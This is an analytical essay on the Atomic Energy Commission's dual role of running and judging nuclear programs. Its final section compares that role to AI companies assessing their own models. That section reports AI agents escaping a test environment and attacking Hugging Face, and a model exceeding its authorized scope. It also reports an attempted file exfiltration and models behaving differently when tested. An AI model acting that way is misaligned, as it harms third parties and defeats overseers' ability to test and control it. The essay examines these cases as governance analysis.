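| Commercial reactors | Power companies | NRC |
| Reactors demonstrating new technology for commercial use | ERDA, often with companies | NRC |
| The government's other research reactors | ERDA | ERDA |
| Nuclear weapons production and testing | ERDA | ERDA |

Most of the NRC's staff had regulated reactors for the AEC, and they kept most of the same rules. But unlike the AEC's commissioners, the NRC's did not have to spend most of their time developing new reactors, and they could refuse a license without damaging another of their own programs.

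### Weapons work after the split

Military work was the largest part of what ERDA inherited. In the 1975 budget it accounted for $1.54 billion, more than the AEC's civilian energy programs. The Senate Committee on Government Operations expected ERDA to carry out this work "in much the same manner" as the AEC. An assistant administrator for environment and safety would monitor the agency's work but would report to the same administrator as the official in charge of weapons. The committee asked for a one-year study of whether to move the weapons programs to the Defense Department, which was a separate question from whether an outside body should check their safety.

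Congress had therefore dealt with the AEC's relations with the companies it licensed, but not with its practice of judging the safety of its own operations, such as the tests that had sent fallout over St. George. Secrecy would have made outside regulation harder for weapons than for power plants, since the NRC holds its licensing hearings in public. But inspectors can have security clearances, and much of the danger to workers and neighbors came from ordinary industrial hazards and radioactive waste, which a regulator could oversee without revealing bomb designs.

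ERDA also took over the AEC's research into the health of its own workers. Thomas Mancuso of the University of Pittsburgh had been studying workers at the Hanford plutonium plant under a government contract. Officials ended his contract and gave the study to laboratories that already worked for the agency. His supporters believed he was being punished for refusing to help reassure the public, while the officials cited administrative and scientific reasons. Other researchers criticized Mancuso's methods, so some of the officials' doubts may have been sincere, as John Totter's doubts about Gofman may have been. But the agency was in effect the workers' employer, and because it was choosing who would investigate whether the work had given them cancer, even an honest decision would have looked suspicious.

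More than a decade after the split, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to examine the Department of Energy's weapons plants. Its members could investigate and make public recommendations, but they could not license a plant, and the secretary of energy could reject their advice if he explained why. The department later transferred management of its long-term studies of workers' health to the Department of Health and Human Services, though it continued to pay for much of the research. Both reforms made problems harder to hide, but neither gave outsiders the power over weapons work that the NRC had over commercial reactors.

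Nuclear weapons have remained the larger part of the Department of Energy's work. Its chief historian, Eric Boyle, said that in recent years more than two-thirds of the department's budget had gone to the legacy of weapons development, including the stockpile, research and environmental cleanup (Department of Energy, 2025).

### The regulator since 2025

In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to decide applications by fixed deadlines and to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. He also told it to reconsider its reliance on the linear model of radiation risk and on the rule that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. In a companion order he directed the Department of Energy to authorize privately built test reactors, which would not need an NRC license. When a lapse in funding later stopped the NRC's normal operations,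 the agency said it would continue the work specified in Executive Order 14300 along with its critical health and safety functions.

Supporters of the changes make a serious argument that a regulator concerned only with radiation may demand precautions that cause more deaths than they prevent. People blame a regulator for an accident at a plant it approved, but rarely for the pollution from a coal plant that kept running because a reactor was delayed. Asking the regulator to consider benefits is not new either, since in 1974 the Senate committee wanted it to report every year on the benefits, costs and risks of commercial nuclear power. If very small doses are harmless, or much less harmful than the linear model implies, some of the money that companies spend on reducing them would do more good elsewhere.

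The objection is that reporting the benefits of nuclear power is different from weighing them when deciding whether a particular reactor is safe enough. Weighing them brings back part of the AEC's old position. Congress could better account for the harm from coal by regulating coal more strictly, or by paying for more staff to review reactors, while leaving the NRC to judge the reactors. Whether to change the radiation model is also a scientific question. When a president who wants more reactors orders a review of it, the public has a reason to distrust the answer, even if the answer is right.

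The arrangement for test reactors is even closer to that of the 1950s, because the Department of Energy both promotes the technology and decides whether a private company may run it. In 1974 the senators did the opposite by extending the NRC's authority to the government's own demonstration reactors, partly so that NRC staff would learn about new designs before companies applied to sell them. The department's defenders can argue that its laboratories have more expertise in unusual reactors than the NRC does, and that a small test reactor usually holds much less radioactive material than a commercial plant. This is a good reason for the department to help with the review, but the NRC could use the department's expertise and still make the decision itself.

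Deadlines are easier to defend, since an applicant should not have to wait indefinitely for an answer. They work less well when the missing information can only come from experiments. In 1956 the safeguards committee could not say when anyone would know enough about the Fermi reactor to run it safely, and a deadline would not have sped up the experiments. A regulator in that position today could still refuse the license, but it would have to do so while under presidential orders to approve reactors more quickly.

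## How far the dual mandate explains the agency's conduct

In each of the eight cases, somebody found, or could have found, that a hazard was worse than officials had told the people who faced it.

| Case | Who held the data | Who judged the risk | Main adverse finding | What became of it | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada fallout, 1953 | AEC test organization | The same organization | Doses near or above the public limit in a few places | Close to suppressed | Semiannual report to Congress; later the *Allen* lawsuit |
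| Sheep deaths | AEC, Public Health Service and Army | AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine | Some veterinarians thought radiation had contributed | Disputed; the AEC's report left out the dissent | The owners' lawsuit and the 1979 hearings |
| Strontium-90 | AEC and Defense Department | AEC | Debris was leaving the stratosphere faster than the AEC had estimated | Disputed and delayed | Senator Anderson's release of two letters |
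| Iodine-131 | AEC for gamma readings; nobody for milk in 1953 | AEC | Thyroid doses of perhaps 120–440 rads to infants in St. George | Unstudied in 1953, disputed in 1963 | Knapp's paper and the 1963 hearings |
| Utah health studies | Public Health Service | The Service, with AEC comments | 28 leukemia deaths against 19 expected; more thyroid nodules than in Arizona | Delayed | Publication of the school survey in 1971; later leukemia research |
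| Uranium mines | Public Health Service | No agency accepted the job | Radon far above the limit for other workplaces | Suppressed where the miners were concerned | Cancer deaths and the 1967 hearings |
| Permitted dose | Livermore and outside scientists | AEC and Federal Radiation Council | 16,000 to 32,000 cancer deaths a year if everyone received the permitted average | Disputed, after an attempt at censorship | Gofman and Tamplin's talks and Senate testimony |
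| Reactor accidents | AEC and Brookhaven | AEC | Up to 45,000 deaths in the worst case | Suppressed | Critics' requests; the AEC's release of the drafts in the 1970s |

Officials clearly suppressed a central finding in two of these cases, the reactor accidents and the mines. In the case of the mines, most of the suppression was by the Public Health Service, which neither bought ore nor tested bombs. In 1980 The Christian Science Monitor reasoned that if the AEC had deceived the public about the sheep, it had deceived it generally about fallout. That conclusion goes too far, because the AEC published Knapp's paper and paid for much of the research its critics used.

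Eight controversies also cannot show how often the AEC misled people, since hazards that it handled well attract less attention. The AEC protected workers from beryllium, for example, under the same mandate it had when it left the protection of the miners to the states.

The conflict usually cited, between promoting private nuclear power and regulating it, cannot explain much of the AEC's early record, because Congress did not give the agency those jobs until 1954. By then the agency had dropped its fallout announcements, published its sheep report and refused to set rules for the mines, and its monitors had decided against sampling milk. The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989) describes a Senate staff report, also mainly about 1947 to 1954, on weapons-plant workers whom the government had exposed to potential dangers without warning them. A broader conflict,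 between running a dangerous program and judging its dangers, might explain more of the early record.

### The structural argument

The best-known official statement of the broader argument is *The forgotten guinea pigs* (1980), a report on the Nevada tests by the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce. Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA* quotes the letter presenting its findings, written by Bob Eckhardt, who chaired the subcommittee responsible. Eckhardt wrote that a conflict in the AEC's authority had left its decisions "weighted in favor of promoting the nuclear weapons testing program". He thought the conflict had continued under the AEC's successors, which still had the main responsibility for research on radiation and health and controlled the money for it. This gave the results, he wrote, "a bias, or at the very least, an appearance of a bias". The report recommended giving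 the job of protecting people to an agency whose main mission was public health.

Eckhardt's strongest point is about research money, because it does not depend on anyone lying. He is less convincing when he lists the NRC among the successor agencies with a conflict of interest, since Congress had given it no promotional role.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that an agency with several goals will tend to neglect any goal that is hard to measure and interferes with one that is easier to measure. On this theory, well-meaning officials can neglect safety without being lazy or captured by an industry. The agency could look for better ways to measure the neglected goal, but its history and the professional outlook of its staff often discourage this. Biber's main example is the Forest Service, which some observers have accused of putting timber ahead of its other duties.

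The theory fits the AEC well. Its commissioners could tell the President how many bombs they had tested and how much uranium they had bought, but nobody could count the cancers that a test would cause twenty years later. Science for the People's *The Atomic Establishment*, a review of a book critical of the AEC, quotes the book's complaint about the agency's good safety record, which the AEC based on how few accidents had made employees miss work. That measure leaves out many deaths from radiation.

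Biber's theory also helps explain why the AEC treated beryllium and radon so differently, which a simple conflict of interest cannot explain. The harm from beryllium appeared soon enough to affect the agency's decisions.

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) tested a related idea on a broad set of federal agencies. Agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people. The AEC was in this position with reactor companies, which it had to both help and restrain. In Nevada it had to restrain its own weapons testing, which is arguably harder.

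### Measurement, proof and careers

An agency that runs a program usually decides what to measure. By 1954 the AEC had measured strontium-90 in samples from about twenty foreign countries, but nobody had tested the milk in St. George for iodine.

The AEC also interpreted other people's findings. In 1956 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, wanted an analysis of the National Academy of Sciences report on radiation and its British counterpart. The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) replied that it had undertaken one, which would also cover an article by Hermann Muller, a critic of the agency. After the 1963 test ban, Dunning, who had written some of the safety criteria, produced the agency's pamphlet on the health effects of testing.

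The AEC held its critics to a higher standard of proof than its spokesmen. Its staff made eleven objections to Weiss's leukemia paper, yet an AEC official had told the public that the tests had no effect on people.

Demanding statistical proof favored the AEC even when everyone calculated honestly. Weiss expected 19.2 leukemia deaths in his two counties at national rates. To be statistically significant, the count had to reach 28, the lowest number that chance alone would equal or exceed less than 5 percent of the time. The AEC staff's figures implied that fallout had caused about 1.6 extra cases. If all were fatal, they would have raised the expected number of deaths to 20.8, and a study like Weiss's would have counted 28 or more only about one time in thirteen. The other twelve times, an official could have announced that there was no significant evidence of harm, even though fallout had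 killed one or two people.

Lawyers and press officers also influenced the scientific reviews. At one meeting in September 1965, officials discussed the government's liability, the wording of a press release and the validity of the leukemia paper. Bernard Trum was helping to defend the government against the sheep owners while he tried to change the veterinarians' minds. A reviewer worried about a lawsuit may be right about the science, but he is likely to look harder for errors in findings that would hurt his side's case.

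Some of the scientists also depended on the AEC for their living. Robert Thompsett, who signed the retraction that Trum had drafted for him, ran his pet hospital under an AEC contract. Two Livermore scientists who thought Gofman's calculations were right refused to help him because they had no professorship to fall back on. Neither example proves that anyone changed his scientific opinion for money, and the Livermore scientists kept theirs but stayed quiet.

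### Hacker and the official historians

Hacker's *Elements of controversy* (1994) defends the AEC's safety work at the tests. After a decade of research in the agency's records and the medical literature, Hacker concluded that the AEC had taken every precaution to avoid harming participants and bystanders, and that the precautions seemed to have worked. He was more critical of top officials in Washington, who cared most about the success of the weapons and had claimed that testing involved no risk at all. He thought the gap between that claim and the truth explained why people stayed angry for so long.

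Some later evidence supports him on the harm. Cibola Citizen reports that a 2005 National Research Council study found that fallout was unlikely, in most cases, to have been a substantial cause of a person's cancer. But "every precaution" is too strong, because monitors had declined to sample milk and hardly any residents wore film badges before 1957. Workers at the tests had gaps in their protection too. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Testing*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that the records understated some people's external doses in two Pacific test series. Ground crews had also not always worn breathing protection around contaminated aircraft.

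Critics of the agency can exaggerate too. Deseret News' *Big lie mushroomed into death downwind* traces a "cavalier attitude" to the AEC's announcement that it would begin testing in Nevada in three weeks, with "adequate assurance of safety". The complaint is fair about the announcement, but "cavalier" does not fairly describe the men who later lived in the towns around the site to monitor fallout.

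The AEC's honesty cannot be judged by the low doses alone. After its own committee's 1954 report, officials had no basis for telling people there was no risk, no matter how few of them eventually fell ill.

Hacker had his own institutional connection, to the Department of Energy. Oregon State University's *Barton C. Hacker Papers, 1955-1995* lists his files from the department's Dosimetry Research Project, beginning in 1979. Bruce Church, who wrote the foreword to Hacker's book, gave an oral history to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. According to the university's summary, research had dispelled many myths about fallout without ending "public paranoia and mistrust". But the department delayed Hacker's book for five years, so it evidently did not see the book as helpful publicity.

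Hacker's distinction between the test site and Washington supports part of the structural argument, since the officials he blames had the most at stake in the weapons program. But the argument does not fit every case. Shields Warren, Charles Dunham and John Totter, who all reportedly tried to silence or sideline an inconvenient scientist, came from the Division of Biology and Medicine, and Dunning worked in operational safety. These men had judged the hazards themselves, and a new finding could mean they had been wrong.

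Other official historians have written about the agency with some sympathy for its difficulties. Mazuzan and Walker, the NRC's historians, thanked Richard Hewlett, formerly the AEC's chief historian, and Jack Holl, his successor at the Department of Energy, for their help. Despite their closeness to the subject, they reported awkward facts, such as Dunham's private admission to Kennedy about what continued testing would have meant. They explain much of the AEC's early conduct by the priority Congress gave to weapons. The agency put off major civilian initiatives until the weapons program was well established.

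### Urgency, secrecy and uncertainty

In 1953, AEC staff thought they were in an arms race that their country could not risk losing; they were not protecting a commercial industry. This urgency explains why they tested in Nevada and planned the first series so hurriedly. It poorly explains why they omitted precautions such as handing out film badges or sampling milk, which would hardly have delayed a bomb. The arms race also cannot explain why the AEC hid accident estimates for commercial power plants in 1965.

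Secrecy caused harm, partly because it kept out people who might have noticed mistakes. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* describes how the AEC and the Defense Department decided between themselves what counted as "safe" for soldiers and experimental subjects at the tests.

The AEC could share secrets when it wanted to. In 1951, fallout got into the cotton used to make Kodak's film and ruined a substantial amount of the film. The AEC then agreed to tell Kodak about coming shots, however secret they were, according to Richard Miller's book *Under the Cloud*, as quoted in Cibola Citizen. A company can keep a secret better than a town can, so this does not prove that the AEC could have given residents the same notice. But the cloud from the Harry test reached St. George nearly four hours after the explosion, when a warning about it would have revealed little. Kodak's losses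 were also easy to measure, which fits Biber's theory.

Scientific uncertainty is the most sympathetic explanation for the agency's conduct. *The controversy over radiation safety*, a historical overview, links the public disputes over fallout and nuclear power to doubts about the effects of exposure. Those doubts explain why honest scientists disagreed about Gofman's numbers, but not why the AEC so often erred in the same direction in public. Inside the agency, the errors went both ways. Dunning's method seems to have overestimated external doses during Plumbbob, and the sheep investigators chose assumptions meant to give a maximum. If uncertainty were the whole explanation, officials would probably have said "we don't know" in public more often.

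### Other agencies and other countries

The Public Health Service had no mandate to promote nuclear technology, yet it behaved only somewhat better than the AEC, which suggests that promotion was not the main cause of the AEC's conduct. The Service's doctors looked for leukemia and thyroid disease in Utah, and one of its veterinarians repeatedly asked for surveys of the sheep ranges. But the Service was less willing to inform the public than to investigate. It hid the radon danger from the miners, cleared its fallout announcements with the White House and left its leukemia count unpublished. The comparison is imperfect because the AEC paid for some of the Service's monitoring.

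Health agencies could also be slow after the AEC was abolished. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1997, Senator Specter recalled that in 1982 Congress had ordered the government to develop methods of estimating Americans' exposure to fallout. Although the National Cancer Institute had no weapons program to defend, it took fifteen years to publish its iodine study, partly because old doses were difficult to reconstruct.

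Comparisons with foreign governments are rougher. Britain's Atomic Energy Authority made plutonium for weapons and, like the AEC, judged the safety of its own plants. When its Windscale reactor caught fire in 1957, officials banned milk sales from nearby farms within days, which nobody had done for St. George. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report of the inquiry. The Soviet government had no private nuclear industry to encourage or license, yet it hid an explosion of radioactive waste at the Mayak plutonium plant, also in 1957, for about three decades.

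Two accidents are thin evidence about routine tests, but they suggest that a government rushing to build bombs may conceal hazards under several different organizational structures. Americans had the advantage that Congress, the courts and newspapers could force the release of some of the documents, though often years late.

The amount of dissent inside the AEC counts against any theory that the mandate determined what people there believed. Knapp, Eisenbud, Palfrey, Murray and the 1954 committee on the Nevada site all argued that the agency should tell people more or protect them better, but most of them lacked leverage. The New York office got its way only while it controlled the contracts, and Murray and Knapp reached the public with the help of congressional hearings.

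### What separation would change

Moving safety work to a separate agency would have removed the pressures of a shared budget and chain of command. A regulator with its own research money could have kept Gofman's program, or ended it for purely scientific reasons. It could have published the Brookhaven estimates without damaging a program of its own, and its staff could have challenged the AEC's figures without risking their careers. An outside investigator of the sheep deaths would have had less reason to leave Veenstra's dissent out of the report, though government lawyers would still have wanted to win the lawsuit.

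Separating the AEC's promotional and regulatory roles would not have removed other pressures. The President would still have wanted the bombs, the Treasury would still have paid any damages, and secrecy rules would still have covered the data. Even the Federal Radiation Council largely accepted the AEC's view that the Council's guides should not apply to fallout. Separation would have made the least difference to the Utah health studies, which another agency was already running, and to the mines, where nobody would accept responsibility.

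Splitting an agency can even make things worse. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that separating conflicting missions can lead to neglected goals or poor coordination. Lee (2019), a law professor, similarly objects to giving each agency one core mission, because an agency that puts one goal first may pay attention selectively. Radon in the mines was no agency's core mission, so single-mission agencies could have neglected it too.

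The second agency's powers matter as much as its independence. Biber distinguishes between an agency that can only comment on another's decisions and one that can block them. Commenting creates little burden, but the other agency can ignore it. A power to block is more effective but leads to more lawsuits and delay. In Nevada the Public Health Service could measure fallout but could not stop a nuclear test. The Environmental Protection Agency was separate from the nuclear agencies, but Congress's auditors later worried that it lacked what it needed to protect the public from radiation (GAO, *The Environmental Protection Agency Needs Congressional Guidance and Support*).

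A useful regulator of weapons tests would have needed security clearances, its own monitors and the authority to order a warning or postpone an explosion. The government was slow to accept independent oversight of secret work. In October 1995, according to GAO's *Health and Safety* (1996), a presidential committee was still recommending an independent group to oversee the environmental consequences of classified research.

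Even a strong regulator would have had past decisions to defend. If an independent board had set the public limit at 3.9 roentgens in 1953, Knapp's paper would have embarrassed the board rather than Dunning ten years later, and its members might have been just as quick to find fault with his method. The best safeguard would have been to give the fallout readings to scientists who had played no part in setting the limit.

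## AI developers as judges of their own safety

The companies that build the most capable AI systems largely judge the dangers of those systems themselves, much as the AEC judged the dangers of its own bomb tests. An AI model is the software behind a chatbot or an "agent" that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The company that trains a model also decides how much danger is acceptable, runs most of the tests, chooses whether to release the model and publishes an account of the risks. It needs no license for any of this in the United States.

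In the autumn of 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began letting outside researchers work in their offices. How much independence this adds depends on what the researchers are allowed to see and publish, and on whether anyone has to consider their findings.

### The nuclear analogy

Comparisons of AI with nuclear technology mostly concern bombs and treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and groups them by subject into the early atomic age, military strategy, international agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation come closest to the AEC, but they study the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as models. Several call for a single outside body with a clear mandate to oversee AI companies, and one proposes requiring developers to show that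 certain risks are below a preset level.

Hatz does not discuss the AEC's dual mandate. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for RAND, does not discuss it either. Its nuclear history covers treaties, export controls and the small number of countries that acquired the bomb. This suggests that few writers on AI have examined the AEC as a case of self-assessment. The omission is odd, since the NRC exists only because Congress broke up the AEC. Anyone who starts the history in 1975 may not notice that the NRC never regulated weapons work.

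Critics of the analogy also focus mainly on the spread of weapons. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) mentions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested an NRC for AI, but argues that the two technologies differ too much, partly because anyone can copy an openly released model. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium for governments to control.

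These are strong objections to an international inspectorate for AI, but they have little bearing on who should judge a hazard. The AEC had full control over uranium, and its monitors still decided not to sample the milk in Utah.

Two other differences matter more. The first is that companies, not governments, lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models that firms built in 2023 and only two that governments built. No government therefore has the AEC's early monopoly on the science, and outsiders can test any model a company releases. The second is that AI has so many uses that no single measure can represent its danger, as the roentgen roughly did for external fallout.

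### Limits that the companies write

Leading developers publish policies that tie dangerous abilities to particular precautions, but they can rewrite these policies. They are most tempted to do so when a limit is hard to keep, which is also when the limit does the most good. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, saying it saw little sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes this explanation and thinks competition left the company no choice. That may be too generous, since Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge.

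A company can also leave its danger levels unchanged and release a product that it rates at one of them. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks online, and treated it as "High" for biological and chemical risk. It did this as a precaution and added safeguards against biological misuse, so the release may have been reasonable. But OpenAI itself had defined the level, decided to apply it, designed the safeguards and judged them good enough.

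A report that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows how much can depend on wording. One section covered the risk that AI would speed up the development of more powerful AI. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also read a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

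That is 1.5 percent below two, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at somewhere between about 1.3 and 3 times the earlier rate. "About two" would have been at least as accurate as "not yet two" and given readers a different impression.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated the overall acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had chosen the more reassuring reading of uncertain evidence, as the AEC often did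 with strontium-90. But Anthropic had given the less reassuring version to an outsider who was free to object, which the AEC did not do with its Brookhaven drafts.

The companies have also acted against their commercial interests. In July 2026 agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI announced the incident and published its own technical report and an independent one. It also paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Other developers admitted similar incidents.

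Delays like these must be expensive for companies racing to sell their products, and they are good evidence that self-assessment can lead a developer to hold back a product, though weaker evidence that it does so in time. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. No court has tested these claims.

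### Data, proof and dissent

AI companies choose what outsiders may examine, much as the AEC chose what to measure around St. George. Anyone can test a released model, but companies also keep stronger models for their own use, and leaving these out can change the conclusion. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, while the internal models made the acceleration clear. Testing only public models is a little like relying on the gamma readings in Nevada, which were easy to collect but missed most of the dose to some children's thyroids.

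METR could study the internal models only because Anthropic invited it. It used staff interviews and data that the company supplied over about eleven weeks to estimate that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic cut it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the defense by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

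If a faster AI race is the danger, keeping details from rivals is a better reason for secrecy than the AEC had for hiding its estimates of reactor accidents. But the details that would help rivals are also worth money, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular cut for safety or for profit. People outside the AEC had the same problem with fallout data. METR's readers are better off in one way, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on what was cut. By contrast, when people asked the AEC about the Brookhaven work in 1965, it told them that no new report existed.

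Testing a model raises the same statistical problem as counting leukemia deaths in two small counties. Suppose, for illustration, that a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000. The probability of seeing no such case in 1,000 tests is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

The company would see nothing wrong nine times out of ten. If its customers then gave the model a million tasks, it would do the dangerous thing about a hundred times.

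Unlike bones and milk, AI models can behave differently when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation affected their behavior. A model might therefore behave well in tests and badly in use, so even a very large number of clean tests would not prove it safe. One of the works in Hatz's review proposes requiring developers to prove that a risk is below a set level. This would rightly place the burden of proof on developers, but it would accomplish little if they also judged the proof.

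A company's employees may know about problems that the tests miss, so its treatment of dissenters matters. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

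An employer can have good grounds for dismissing someone who mishandles secrets, and outsiders lack the facts to decide who is right. AEC officials also had some respectable reasons for ending Gofman's and Tamplin's programs. But in both cases the organization that chose the penalty stood to benefit from less criticism, and colleagues could conclude that criticism was risky even if the stated reason was true. AI researchers have one advantage over the two Livermore scientists who refused to help Gofman. Several companies and nonprofits compete to hire people with their skills, so a critic who loses one job can probably find another.

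### Rivals and lawsuits

The AEC raced against the Soviet Union but had no competitor at home, whereas AI companies have several and can lose customers by being careful. Thomas writes that OpenAI responded to this pressure by spending less time on safety tests before release. The people making these decisions may also have more to gain personally than the AEC's salaried officials did. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's findings on its pace came out.

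Competition does benefit safety in one way, however, because it gives rivals and victims a motive to report a developer's failures. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) mentions that Cohere, another AI developer, said a model made by Alibaba had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. A competitor's accusation needs checking, but the Atomic Energy Commission had no competitor measuring fallout in Utah in 1953.

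The law protects AI companies less than it protected the AEC. They cannot claim the discretionary-function exception, which defeated lawsuits by both the downwind residents and the uranium miners, because it protects only the government. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major developer had identified.

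A lawsuit can also force the release of documents, though not quickly. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and some redacted messages, and did not answer detailed questions about at least 80 incidents.

Liability has two weaknesses as a safeguard. Thomas points out that a company could not pay for a catastrophe, so it has little financial reason to worry about the worst cases. The second weakness is that companies may respond to lawsuits by promising less instead of being more careful. The AEC benefited in *Allen* from having made few specific promises, while Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's assurances that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant watch.

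### Who chooses the evaluator

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. They are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand cuts in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

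Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could say, so METR's terms were evidently a concession.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stricter than it is. A bank does not pick its examiner, and the examiner works for an agency that can restrict the bank's business, whereas METR can only publish its opinion. METR accepts donations but not fees, which protects it from the most obvious pressure. Its work still depends on access and computing credits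 from AI companies. Gofman depended on the AEC in a similar way. He had a guaranteed professorship, but he lost his program when the AEC stopped paying for the research.

OpenAI announced its own version in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose four groups and gave each a separate task:

- METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training.
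- Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception over six weeks, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Several researchers thought the program fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety group, who said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI approved, though it can propose others. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist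 yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

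This rule keeps rumors out of the reports, which is fair to the company. It also means an employee's private doubts, like those Gofman heard in his office in the evenings, would be hard to publish without the employer's help. Still, Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing capable partners when nobody was forcing it to.

OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary accord in September 2026. It commits the companies to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but CNBC found that it did not specify who would pay them or how much access they would get.

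Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can evaluate the most general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are closer to the NRC's than anything the American companies have agreed to. But Thomas notes that the Act leaves much of the work of setting technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants, so the companies could still influence what counts as safe.

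Thomas wants Congress to regulate large AI developers the way the United States regulates stockbrokers. Every large developer would have to join an industry body that wrote binding rules, and a new federal agency could reject or change those rules. The body could suspend a model or fine its developer. Mandatory membership would remove Anthropic's excuse that its competitors were not making the same commitments. The body could also hire experts at market wages.

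| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluators | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company | METR relies on donations, with access and computing credits from companies | The company |
| White House accord | The company | Not settled | The company |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Public funds, for the Commission's own staff | The company or the Commission |
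| Thomas's proposal | An industry body under a federal agency | Fees from AI companies | The company, the industry body or the agency |

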